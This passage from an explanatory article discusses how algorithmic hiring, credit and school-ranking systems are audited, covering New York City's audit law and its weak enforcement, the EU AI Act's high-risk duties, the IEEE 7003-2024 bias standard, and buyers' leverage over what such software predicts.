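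Few employers seem to publish audit reports or the notices that tell applicants about a tool. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and those with unfavourable ratios have a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply.

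The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had relied largely on complaints, but a rejected applicant usually cannot know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the employer failed to audit it.

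The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It classifies systems for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also record their design choices, what the system optimises for, and what they assume the data measure. A developer who used absences to represent the risk of leaving school would at least have to state that assumption where a regulator could read it. For most of these systems, though, developers assess their own compliance. The act as passed in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

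The engineering association IEEE has published a voluntary standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024. Organisations that follow it keep a "bias profile", a record of the decisions they make about bias over a system's life. They identify the people whom the system affects, check whether the data represent them, assess the risks, and watch for changes after release. The standard could prompt a team to write down its reasons for choosing a target, but it doesn't give anyone outside the team the power to reject those reasons.

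### Who can audit a purpose

There is little direct evidence that any of these methods changes what organisations build. The playbook provides the most, since it draws on work with hospitals and insurers and describes partners that started to repair their algorithms. But it doesn't report how many organisations finished the repairs, or whether patients were better off. Simson and colleagues worked with public datasets, as did Laufer and colleagues, so neither group had a product to change.

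Audits of outputs have a better record of getting companies to change their products. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru showed that software from three companies was much worse at classifying the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men from images of their faces. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again and reported in 2019 that all three companies had released versions that narrowed the gap. Publicity probably helped, as did the companies' ability to improve their software without changing its purpose. The new versions still classified people's sex from their faces, so they would not have satisfied someone who objected to that task.

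Auditing a design's purpose requires access to the reasons behind it and the authority to reject it, and few people have both. Internal auditors can read the documents but answer to the managers who approved the project. Outside researchers can publish what they like but often see only the system's outputs. A court can order a firm to hand over its records, but only after someone sues, and the American government is making such suits harder to win. The people affected may understand the problem best and have the least power. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, asked the city to stop its welfare-fraud project, but the city continued it.

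Buyers may have more leverage than they realise before they sign a contract. The school can refuse to pay for software unless the supplier states in writing what the software predicts, and it can ask its language teacher whether that is the right thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a similar effort at a health plan, whose ethics program brought together doctors, employers, policy makers and patients to write a framework for staff to consult when they use or buy algorithms. If the school set up a committee like that and gave it a veto, parents of newcomers on the committee could reject the absence model before it was used to rank children.
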